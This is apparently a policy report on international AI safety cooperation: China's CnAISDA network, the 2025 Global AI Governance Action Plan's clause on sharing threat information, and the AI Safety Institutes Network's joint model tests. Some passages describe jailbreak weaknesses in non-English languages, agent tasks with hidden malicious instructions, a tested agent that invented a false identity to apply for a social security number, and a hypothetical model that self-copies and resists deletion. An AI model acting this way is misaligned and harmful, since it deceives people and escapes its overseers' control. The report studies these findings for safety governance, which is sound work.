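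CnAISDA has no legal powers over developers. This is less unusual than its lack of staff, since the British institute also started without such powers. As a network, CnAISDA could in principle rely on its members' authority, but the regulator with real power over releases is not a member, and the most capable member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has little authority of its own. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it tests, which would make some companies reluctant to give it access to their systems.

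CnAISDA's published documents also create no duty to receive or pass on reports. If engineers at a Chinese company found that a new model could copy itself to other computers and resist deletion, neither the Paris initiative nor the members' later commitments would require them to tell CnAISDA, or require CnAISDA to tell the British institute. Yao or Xue could call people abroad, and they know many of the right ones. But a warning would depend on whether they had heard about the problem and felt free to discuss it.

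In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, said publicly that the founders had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), no official had confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had already suggested that the commission might be CnAISDA's backer, and Huo's appearance is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. "Support" could mean anything from money to permission, and Huo didn't describe a mandate to collect information.

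### Two World AI Conferences

Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's first major event after Paris, a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. No earlier main session of the conference had focused explicitly on safety. Yao, Bengio and two other Turing Award winners took part, and the state broadcaster carried the event online, as CGTN's *Live* (2025) shows. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CnAISDA's panels also discussed technical methods for verifying international agreements and the risks of many AI agents interacting.

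CnAISDA's members also released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which CAICT led. It updates the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reproduced the full text in Chinese and English. Signatories promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, publish their models' limitations and study the misuse of frontier AI. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including "the exchange of experiences and best practices in risk identification, assessment, and mitigation".

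The framework is the closest CnAISDA has come to setting obligations, but the members call it industry self-regulation. In the fourth commitment, companies promise to "identify and report" security vulnerabilities in their infrastructure. They do not say to whom, and the context suggests internal reporting. In the fifth, they promise to inform the public of potential risks, which they can do with a paragraph in the model's documentation. No company promised to notify CnAISDA or a foreign government of a specific incident.

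The record of compliance is not encouraging. CAICT collected 43 examples of how signatories were implementing the original commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples rather generic. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a similar international pledge, launched at the Seoul summit, had fulfilled it. Companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, still belongs to the scheme. Using a website run by CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance, Concordia AI counted five new signatories in addition to the original 17, which included DeepSeek. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both accounts could be right if the website still listed companies that had signed only the earlier version.

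During the conference, Xue's and Fu's centres at Tsinghua ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford. It was the 2025 event most relevant to warnings, though it was not held under CnAISDA's name. Participants came from Asia, Europe and the Americas, but the meeting's rules barred them from attributing remarks, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed a working channel.

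CnAISDA returned to the World AI Conference on 18 July 2026 with a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) does not name any foreign safety institute among the participants, though staff from some institutes may have attended as members of a delegation.

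The programme was more technical than the launch in Paris. Yao said the main dangers were misuse, loss of control during long tasks and the erosion of people's thinking skills. He presented Tsinghua's progress on automated evaluation of frontier models and argued for open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, and what role safety research institutions should play. The discussion was about how to test, and the organisers reported no agreement to exchange test results.

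Speakers at a conference session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence made a more direct proposal, according to the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo's co-author. They suggested that countries with different laws could still agree on a common classification of incidents, a standard reporting format and thresholds for urgent cases. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced the danger of collisions without trusting each other. Graylin did not connect the proposal with CnAISDA.

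The July meeting is the latest CnAISDA activity that its organisers have documented, and their account mentions no secretariat, director, budget or legal mandate. The account lists the same eight institutions as in Paris and describes CnAISDA as a collaborative network. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the website as accessed in April 2026, so it was still online then. CnAISDA does not appear in any headline of Concordia AI's newsletter from May to the end of October 2026, although the newsletter covered a new version of TC260's safety framework and talks between China and the United States. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because CnAISDA meets behind closed doors and would rarely make headlines.

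### A voice abroad, or influence at home

Critics say that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. After the launch, Geopolitechs wrote that grouping institutions under one name would mean little without an agenda, authority and resources, and that the arrangement suggested the government had not yet decided on its approach. Singer and his co-authors also concluded that CnAISDA's main job was representation. The Third Plenum had called for an oversight system, but they wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

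CnAISDA's defenders can accept most of this description. Before February 2025, a foreign institute that wanted to discuss frontier risks with China had to choose among rival bodies without knowing which the government backed. CnAISDA now provides a point of contact, which Singer and colleagues call a "docking point". It is a network of existing organisations, and Canada, France and India had also divided the work of a safety institute in this way. Triolo argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. He sees a useful division of labour, with Shanghai building the tools for testing frontier models and Beijing working out which risks to test for. He concedes that China has not yet combined these strengths in a trusted, independent evaluator.

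CnAISDA is useful as a counterpart, but its value depends on what it can find out. If the British institute discovered a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, CnAISDA could probably get the message to the right people in China, which would be a real improvement on 2024. It would be much less useful for passing warnings from China to Britain, because it has no findings of its own and no right to see anyone else's.

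The other argument in CnAISDA's defence is that it gives a platform to experts who fear a catastrophe. It did put them in front of officials and a large audience in Shanghai, but it's less clear how much they needed it. Yao had been organising meetings of Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, and he organised another in London in April 2026 without CnAISDA. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that scientists at the London meeting warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill could, within a year, acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities of states.

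Singer and colleagues saw possible signs that CnAISDA had influenced China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This language is close to what a warning scheme needs. But Zheng Nanning, who briefed the session, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. The government had added AI to the national emergency response plan on 25 February 2025, two weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris. Officials must have drafted that change earlier, and Concordia AI traces it to the Third Plenum of 2024. The leadership was therefore moving in this direction before CnAISDA could have had much effect.

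Observers of the 2026 conference disagreed about how far the concern had spread. President Xi spoke there for the first time, and Triolo called his remarks on safety groundbreaking. Graylin reported in the same publication that regulators still cared mainly about politically sensitive content, and that Chinese developers treated safety as a compliance matter and gave loss of control almost no priority. Several developers told him that American chip restrictions made this worse because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. That argument suits the companies' interests, but testing does use scarce chips. Concordia AI reported that by September the regulator had itself drawn attention to loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

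CnAISDA may also have a rival as China's representative abroad. After China proposed a world AI organisation in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. CnAISDA held its closed-door meeting in July 2026, two days after governments signed the treaty for that organisation. The meeting's organisers still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

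## July 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and its clause on sharing risk information

On 26 July 2025, the day of CnAISDA's plenary in Shanghai, the conference hosting the plenary published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the plan's 13 points cover other subjects, from energy use to public services, but the tenth calls for sharing information about threats from AI. China's 2023 Initiative had asked only for exchanges about governance, so on paper the plan was a step towards countries warning each other. The size of that step depends on a single clause, which has different meanings in the Chinese and English versions.

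### Who issued the plan, and what it commits anyone to

The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names the conference as the publisher. It uses "we" and lists no governments. Liu Dian's *A new paradigm* (2025), a commentary in China Daily, calls the plan a joint initiative of China "and global partners". *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards institute ANSI, treats the plan as China's own and says Premier Li Qiang announced it.

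The American description fits what happened next. Four days later, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the plan to the Secretary-General in China's name. His letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu Cong, 2025, UN Spanish edition), presents the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and asks the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Circulation gives a text a reference number and translations into the UN's languages, but the Assembly did not vote on the plan.

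The plan is a call to action. Nobody signed or ratified it, and there is nothing to join. Its preamble calls on "all parties to take concrete and effective actions". The English text contains neither "shall" nor "must", the usual words for obligations in treaties. All six sentences of point 10 begin with "We need to", which presents the tasks as a group's shared needs. The Chinese sentences have no subject and no "need", only bare verbs such as "explore", "improve" and "increase", in the style of a domestic policy document, so they list tasks without specifying who should carry them out.

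The plan devotes one point to safety. The first seven points cover development and its inputs: innovation, industry, computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. Safety also comes up briefly in point 5, which mentions safety guidelines for open-source communities, and in point 9, which calls for regular safety assessments of the AI that governments use in hospitals, schools and transport. The plan never mentions catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control, and it uses the word "frontier" only once, to describe AI as a new frontier in human development. It is more cautiously worded than what CnAISDA's founders had written five months earlier, which discussed catastrophic and existential risks.

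### Where point 10 came from

Nearly every phrase in point 10 has a close counterpart in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), voluntary guidance that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote for domestic use. Point 10 seems to condense more than twenty pages of that document into six sentences. The Framework shows what the phrases mean to Chinese officials.

Point 10 begins with "timely risk assessment", followed by measures for prevention and response. The Chinese term, 风险研判, means analysing a situation and reaching a judgement about it, which is broader than testing a model. The aim is a "widely recognized safety governance framework". The Global AI Governance Action Plan doesn't say who would make the judgements, or whether one country would tell another what it had concluded.

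"Categorized and tiered management" means sorting AI systems by what they do, where people use them and how risky they are, and regulating the risky ones more strictly. The Action Plan keeps this approach but omits TC260's proposal that authorities also register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. An international register would have been useful for warnings, because a government cannot ask about a powerful foreign model unless it knows the model exists.

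The "risk testing and evaluation system" comes from the same passage of the framework, which would have officials test AI systems according to their level of risk. "Traceability management systems" could mean two things. In the framework's section on the subject, the phrase refers to digital certificates for public AI services and to visible or hidden labels that show where AI-generated content came from. Elsewhere, TC260 asks companies to trace the end use of their systems so that nobody uses them to make weapons of mass destruction. The Action Plan gives the purpose as preventing "misuse and abuse", which suits either meaning, since labels help viewers spot fake videos and tracing end use could help investigators find out who had used a model in an attack.

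Under the framework, emergency response means written plans, regular drills and rapid handling of incidents. TC260 was already turning this into instructions for companies. In December 2024 it published a draft guide that classifies security incidents by type and grade and sets out how providers of generative AI should respond, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. The public had less than two weeks to comment.

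Only the last sentence of point 10 explicitly concerns relations between countries. It recommends "open platforms to share best practices" and international cooperation on safety. The clause on sharing threat information comes earlier, among tasks that each government could carry out at home. A government could read it as advice to build a domestic reporting system. The equivalent system in TC260's framework is domestic, and the authorities set it up with Chinese developers and service providers. The preamble calls for global action, so an international reading is also natural, and the text doesn't settle which is meant.

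### What countries would share

The English clause calls for promoting "the sharing of information" and the development of "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats". It is unclear whether "of AI safety risks and threats" applies to the information, the emergency response or both. If it applies only to the response, the clause does not specify what the shared information should be about. The odd phrase "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" appears word for word in a heading of TC260's English framework, so the translators probably copied it.

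The Chinese original, as published by the state news agency Xinhua, is clearer. It reads 推进威胁信息共享和应急处置机制建设, literally "advance the building of mechanisms for sharing threat information and handling emergencies". It specifies threat information and calls for mechanisms, meaning standing arrangements. The English version of this clause does not mention mechanisms, though its point 6 includes a "global mechanism/platform" for sharing the data that developers use to build AI.

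The UN's translators had both the Chinese and English originals when they produced the Spanish version in the annex to Fu Cong's letter. There, the clause refers to exchanging information and to emergency responses to the risks and threats of AI. It again doesn't specify what the information is about, and it omits the mechanisms. Diplomats who read the plan in English or Spanish therefore received a vaguer proposal than the one in Chinese.

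"Threat information" could still be read narrowly or broadly. In cybersecurity the term usually refers to facts about attackers and their methods, such as the addresses they use or the flaws they exploit. Under that reading, a country might report a gang that used a chatbot to write ransomware, but not a laboratory test in which an unreleased model gave good advice on growing a pathogen. TC260's domestic list of things to track is broader, covering vulnerabilities, defects, risks, threats and safety incidents. If "threat information" in the Action Plan covers the same list, the clause would include most of what another country could use to protect itself.

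The table uses the six questions from the nuclear and health treaties to compare point 10 with what TC260 had already written for use inside China.

| Question | Action Plan, point 10 | TC260's framework of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | "Risks and threats" in English, "threat information" in Chinese; no definition or threshold | Safety and security incidents, and vulnerabilities that a provider detects in operation |
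| Who must send it? | Nobody in particular; the plan addresses "all parties" | AI service providers |
| Who receives it? | No recipient | The "competent authorities" |
| How fast? | No deadline; "timely" describes risk assessment only | "Promptly", with no limit in hours |
| What stays confidential? | No rule for warnings; general rules on personal data | No rule for incident reports |
| What happens next? | Emergency response, without any steps | Emergency plans, drills and rapid handling |

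In its domestic guidance, TC260 gave at least rough answers to all six questions except the one on confidentiality. The guidance is voluntary, so "must" is too strong a word for what TC260 asks of companies. Still, Chinese officials had a workable outline of an incident reporting system ten months before the Action Plan, and the plan includes almost none of it. Point 10 contains little or nothing on the first two questions, which matter most for a duty to warn.

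The official English text of the Action Plan never mentions monitoring. The Chinese text does not contain the usual word for monitoring (监测), or the words for early warning (预警) and notifying others of an event (通报). The closest it comes is the risk assessment in the first sentence, which presupposes that somebody is watching AI systems but does not ask countries to watch them together. Before the Action Plan, TC260 had called for authorities to "continuously track and analyze" risks and incidents, and the Chinese version of CnAISDA's initiative had proposed giving early warning of dangerous systems.

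### Testing as a form of aid

Point 12, on helping developing countries build up their AI abilities, also bears on risk information. In it, the plan encourages leading AI countries to take six kinds of action, including "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". The Chinese text adds that countries would build the platforms jointly (共建).

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. For example, a regulator in Nairobi might accept a Shanghai laboratory's certificate that a Chinese chatbot refuses to explain how to make poisons. Kenya would save the cost of testing the chatbot itself, and the developer would reach the Kenyan market sooner. This works only if the two countries agree on what to test and how.

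However, a certificate carries much less information than a warning. The Kenyan regulator learns that a model passed, but a model that failed would arrive without a certificate or not arrive at all, and nobody would have to explain why. Recognizing certificates would warn regulators only if the laboratory had to withdraw them when it found new flaws and give its reasons. The plan does not discuss this.

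One practical reason for putting the platforms under development aid is that many poorer countries lack the staff to test advanced models and may have to rely on results from elsewhere. China had also taken this approach before, in CnAISDA's six-point initiative, which made testing platforms part of capacity building. Chinese developers, whose models have spread widely in Asia and Africa, would also benefit commercially from easier acceptance abroad. The Chinese edition of a July 2026 review from Fudan University argues that the absence of mutual recognition raises companies' costs, and cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that about 70 per cent of multinational companies will have to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions by 2028.

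Placing mutual recognition in point 12 limits its value for sharing risk information, because under that point leading countries recognise or supply tests for the benefit of developing ones. The plan does not propose that China, the United States and Britain recognise each other's assessments, although the most capable models, and many of the people best able to find dangers in them, are in a handful of countries. Testers in most developing countries would have little to share in return, so recognition would in practice be mainly one-way.

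### A first opening, or diplomatic language

Supporters see the Action Plan as a structure to build on, with a general clause agreed first and the details left to later bodies. Liu describes it as a forward-looking framework whose 13 concrete measures combine a philosophy, institutions and practical steps. The Chinese wording supports this view because it calls for building mechanisms, as does China's proposal of a global AI cooperation organisation on the same day, reported by Global Times (2025). Because China circulated the plan at the UN under its own name, a foreign government that wanted a warning channel with Beijing could propose it as a way to carry out point 10, and Chinese officials would find that awkward to reject in principle.

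Sceptics point to the plan's other aims. ANSI reads it as a sign of China's ambition to shape global AI governance as competition in technology intensifies, and notes that it came a few days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. ANSI lists the Chinese plan's main themes as infrastructure, industrial applications, data, openness, sustainability and help for poorer countries, but not safety testing or the sharing of threat information. China gives up nothing by including a short clause of this kind, and its diplomats can then say that they have offered cooperation on safety.

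Liu's description of the plan as "13 concrete measures" is hard to accept, at least for point 10, which doesn't require anyone to do anything in particular. The sceptics' best evidence is that officials knew how to describe a reporting system, as the domestic framework shows, but left the description out of the plan. But short international declarations nearly always leave out detail, and the plan covers all of AI safety in one paragraph. The omission could reflect a lack of interest in cross-border warnings or a wish to publish something that every friendly government could accept. China's later actions on the clause are better evidence.

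### What happened to the clause

The first follow-up was domestic and came on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan, when Chinese authorities released version 2.0 of TC260's framework. The internet regulator guided the work, and China's national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) organised the drafting. The new version made several of point 10's phrases more concrete for Chinese companies. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, identifies a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them as the main changes. Geopolitechs adds that the governance measures include shared risk databases.

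Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report growing concern about severe risks such as the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how China's system for natural disasters and other emergencies could cover AI. It notes that the TC260 framework explicitly calls for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks, and it regards the emergency system, whose structure has been settled since the early 2000s, as a good foundation. China thus had institutions that could act on a warning from home or abroad.

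The international part changed less. In the announcement, as quoted by China Daily, a CNCERT official spoke of a cross-border governance model and wider cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, but offered to share only "technological achievements" with the world. Version 2.0 calls for work through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. The 2024 version had already named all four, although Geopolitechs says version 2.0 goes further by including this call. Nothing in the announcement indicates that foreign governments could consult the risk databases or contribute to them.

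Geopolitechs also expected the internet regulator to keep to its domestic system and leave representation abroad to the new world organisation. If so, the officials most likely to receive incident reports from Chinese companies would have to pass any warning to another part of the state before it could reach foreigners.

China's November 2025 submission to a UN commission, which UNCTAD published, still opened with the 2023 Initiative. Officials evidently did not regard the July 2025 plan as a replacement for the Initiative, though the submission does not show that they had dropped the plan.

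The closest thing to a successor to point 10 is a proposed regional network. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of the Fudan review, reports that ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to promote the launch of a China–ASEAN AI Safety Network. The network is planned to assess the safety of algorithms, give early warning of risks from models, detect deepfakes and coordinate emergency response, among other work. Early warning goes beyond what the Action Plan contains, and a network with known members would at least settle roughly who sends warnings and who receives them. But the ministers agreed only to promote its launch, and the review describes no trigger, deadline or contact points.

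Two other regional texts are weaker. A December 2025 initiative on digital governance between China and ASEAN included a chapter on AI, covering closer coordination on risk response and common safety standards. In a cyberspace action plan for 2025 and 2026, China and African countries agreed to communicate more about AI risks and to prevent misuse jointly. In both texts, governments promise to discuss how to handle risks, so this is again sharing best practice.

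The Fudan review is the most useful single check on the clause because it is sympathetic to the Action Plan and records what has happened since. It concludes that AI governance is moving from principles to mechanisms and projects, but on threat information it is still making recommendations. It proposes a safety cooperation mechanism for developing countries with "timely notification and sharing of safety information and threat intelligence", and says elsewhere that China should promote such mechanisms. It would probably not have recommended this in July 2026 if China had already set one up. The same passage warns against letting security concerns dominate AI governance and says development should stay at its centre.

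The Chinese edition gives an example of what a mechanism for sharing risk information would have to handle. In Project Glasswing, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found more than 10,000 high-risk vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and software around the world during its first month of closed testing. This is threat information in the strictest sense, since anyone who obtained the list could attack the systems on it. The Fudan authors warn that the model was finding flaws faster than people could repair them. In that chapter they propose official dialogue, UN rules, common technical interfaces and meetings between scholars, but they do not discuss how the owner of a vulnerable system in another country would hear about its flaw.

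Most of the follow-up that Yao Xu and colleagues document is capacity building. China ran a third training workshop in October 2025 for 38 participants from 21 countries, Huawei agreed to train 20,000 young Peruvians, and Chinese companies built data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia. By February 2026 Alibaba had released more than 400 open-weight Qwen models, which users had downloaded over a billion times and used to make more than 200,000 derivative models. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen, and a Ugandan team used Qwen to build one that covers 31 languages and serves clinics, schools and public offices.

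This success makes the lack of a channel for sharing risk information more important. TC260 warned in 2024 that security flaws in a foundation model pass to the models that people build on top of it. If Alibaba's engineers found that a short string of text switched off a Qwen model's safeguards, the Ugandan clinics' system might have the same weakness. Alibaba could publish a notice that the Ugandan team might see, but the Action Plan would not require the company or the Chinese government to contact them. The Fudan review lists many projects but no arrangement for doing so.

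China already runs an international warning service for weather hazards. The Chinese edition of the review describes Mazu, a China Meteorological Administration system that uses AI to give early warning of storms, floods and other hazards. By April 2026 seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, had installed it, more than 40 were using it through the cloud, and 153 countries and territories were receiving its data. Weather warnings are much easier to share than warnings about AI, because a typhoon forecast doesn't embarrass companies or help attackers. As of December 2026 there was no public sign that the clause in point 10 had produced anything comparable for dangers from AI.

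## 2024 to 2026: what the network of AI safety institutes shares

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, fourteen months before China published the Action Plan, the leaders of ten other governments and the European Union listed in a written statement what they might do together on AI, including exchanging information about particular models and monitoring incidents. Their institutes have since tested AI models jointly three times and written a common guide to testing. Most of these countries are allies or close partners, so the Network gives a fair idea of how much governments will share about AI when rivalry is not the main obstacle.

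### The founding texts

The Network's founding document is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. The statement is about a page long and mostly concerns science. The leaders wanted to reach a common understanding of AI safety and to make testing methods compatible across borders. They listed steps they "may" take, including "the sharing of information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks" and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents".

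China had not asked for anything this specific in its 2023 Initiative. But the leaders qualified the offer with "as appropriate" as well as "may", so a government could share nothing without breaking its word. The item on incidents is even vaguer, because it does not specify who would monitor them or what counts as one. A government could also monitor incidents at home without telling anyone abroad.

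The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, where they issued a mission statement describing the members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), they agreed to share research findings, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, again "as appropriate". The list does not include incidents. Results from domestic evaluations are more useful than anything in the Action Plan because they concern real models.

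According to a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, the American hosts also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (such as AI-generated images and voices), a joint statement on risk assessment, and the findings of a first joint test. The United States became the Network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

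### Ten members, without China

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that an American announcement in September 2024 made Kenya the last founding member instead. Kenya had not signed the statement, so the fact that China didn't sign can't fully explain why it isn't a member.

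The United States seems to have had the most influence over the network's first membership list. Its secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced and hosted the network's first meeting. The closest thing to a stated reason for leaving China out is the announcement's reference to close coordination with "allies and like-minded partners", quoted in Werner (2024), *U.S. to Host Inaugural International AI Safety Institutes Meeting*. The Seoul Statement does not mention China and sets no conditions for membership, so there was no rule under which China could apply or be refused. As late as February 2025, DigiChina described China's part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests as uncertain.

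In November 2024 China had no national institute that could join the Network, and Elmgren and Guest suggested that it may also have had little wish to copy a type of institute that Britain and the United States invented. CnAISDA, launched three months later, gave China a national institute, at least in China's view, but the Network has not added it. The Network has not added India either, although it has tested models in Indian languages. Singapore's testers used Telugu, and the members later tested Hindi as well.

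People who want China included can point out that the Network's future members and China resolved at Bletchley Park in 2023 to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety. There are also practical reasons to include China, because Chinese open-weight models are used around the world and Chinese testers know the models and their language well. In the Network's tests, Australian researchers ran the independent checks in Mandarin, and Canadian researchers judged the answers in Cantonese. Most of the Network's output is also public, so letting CnAISDA join discussions of testing methods would reveal little that Chinese researchers cannot already read. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, already uses the British institute's testing software.

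The main argument against admission is that it could lead to leaks. Thurnherr warns that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that leaked findings could help a competing state catch up or point it towards research it would not otherwise have tried. Some test methods are themselves dangerous, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires finding the best way to get that help from it. American and British companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that passed their information to a network with Chinese members. Another problem is that CnAISDA cannot make commitments for the Chinese state.

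The objections about leaks are strong for unreleased models and dangerous test methods, but weak for the work of making tests comparable, which has taken up most of the Network's time. Before the first meeting, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) discussed a tiered structure and the possible inclusion of China. Tiers would let CnAISDA join work on methods without receiving anything sensitive. As far as its public documents show, the Network still had a single list of ten members in December 2026.

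### Three joint tests

The joint tests are the best evidence of what members share, because the institutes documented who did what.

| | Pilot, October–November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore in all languages; Japan and Australia in one each; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore, France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |
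| Other named participants | None | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Canada, Japan, Kenya |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the main strand | Not named |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information; two sets of hacking exercises |
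| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 in the fraud and leaks strand |

The pilot tested whether three institutes would get the same results when they gave one model the same questions, and at first they did not. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school mathematics problems, Singapore's testers scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Americans at 96.4. The three teams exchanged code and output logs and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different lengths for its written reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

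This was an easy case, because the model was public and each question had one right answer. On the reading test, where the teams also wrote their prompts differently, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. If a treaty had required a warning whenever a model passed 90 per cent on some dangerous task, a gap like the one in mathematics would have led two institutes to issue a warning and another not to. The testers learned a good deal about testing but almost nothing about whether Llama was dangerous, and they acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy for strong models.

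In the multilingual test, the institutes looked more directly at safety by checking whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were somewhat weaker, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules, was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

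Singapore's team used another AI model to grade the answers, and native speakers at the institutes reviewed its judgments. The reviewers disagreed with the model most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases) and Telugu (15 per cent). The results come from a single run in each language, with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

In July 2025 the members turned to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's team gave two agents simulated tools to do things like send money or read files. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction or a chance to leak private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that one agent behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and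 the other in 14 to 35 per cent. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, and its output included a note that such simulations should be used responsibly.

These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools that certain harmless tasks required. In English, technical failures affected about 30 per cent of harmless tasks. Each model attempted only 156 tasks in each language, again in a single run. The AI graders disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient, so no institute could yet leave the grading to AI.

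In the cybersecurity strand, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models ten attempts at each hacking exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. But faults in the test computers had affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed. The testers therefore recommended checking that every task is solvable before relying on a low score. This matters if a government uses a low score to decide that nobody needs a warning.

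### What the members published and what they kept

The institutes published their methods, their scores and many of their test questions, but not enough to identify which models were risky. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the main strand but do not say which model produced which results, and Seah and colleagues do not name the agents at all. A Kenyan bank choosing an AI agent for customer service could learn that one unnamed model behaved safely about twice as often as another, but not which one to avoid.

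The members defended leaving out the names by saying that they were studying methods and that their samples were too small to rank products fairly. Leaving them out also made the exercises easier for developers to accept. But without the names, the findings are best practice rather than risk information.

Members saw more than the public did. In the pilot, technical staff from the three leading institutes met weekly and reviewed each other's logs. In the later tests, Singapore's team sent the models' answers to the other institutes for review. These logs and answers would help an institute understand a particular weakness. But none of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model, so members do not seem to have learned about any danger before the model's users could have encountered it.

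Some members also depended heavily on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented role of every institute. For the agent test, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's team ran and scored them with its own tools. Neither Kenya's institute nor Canada's ran a model in any documented exercise, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. The records don't show whether either institute wanted a larger role. An institute that does not run models relies on colleagues abroad for its findings, so it has more to gain from a duty to share them.

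Adan and colleagues found no further joint test published by the Network by October 2026, fifteen months after the agent test. Models had improved a great deal in that time.

### Where the leading institutes get their information

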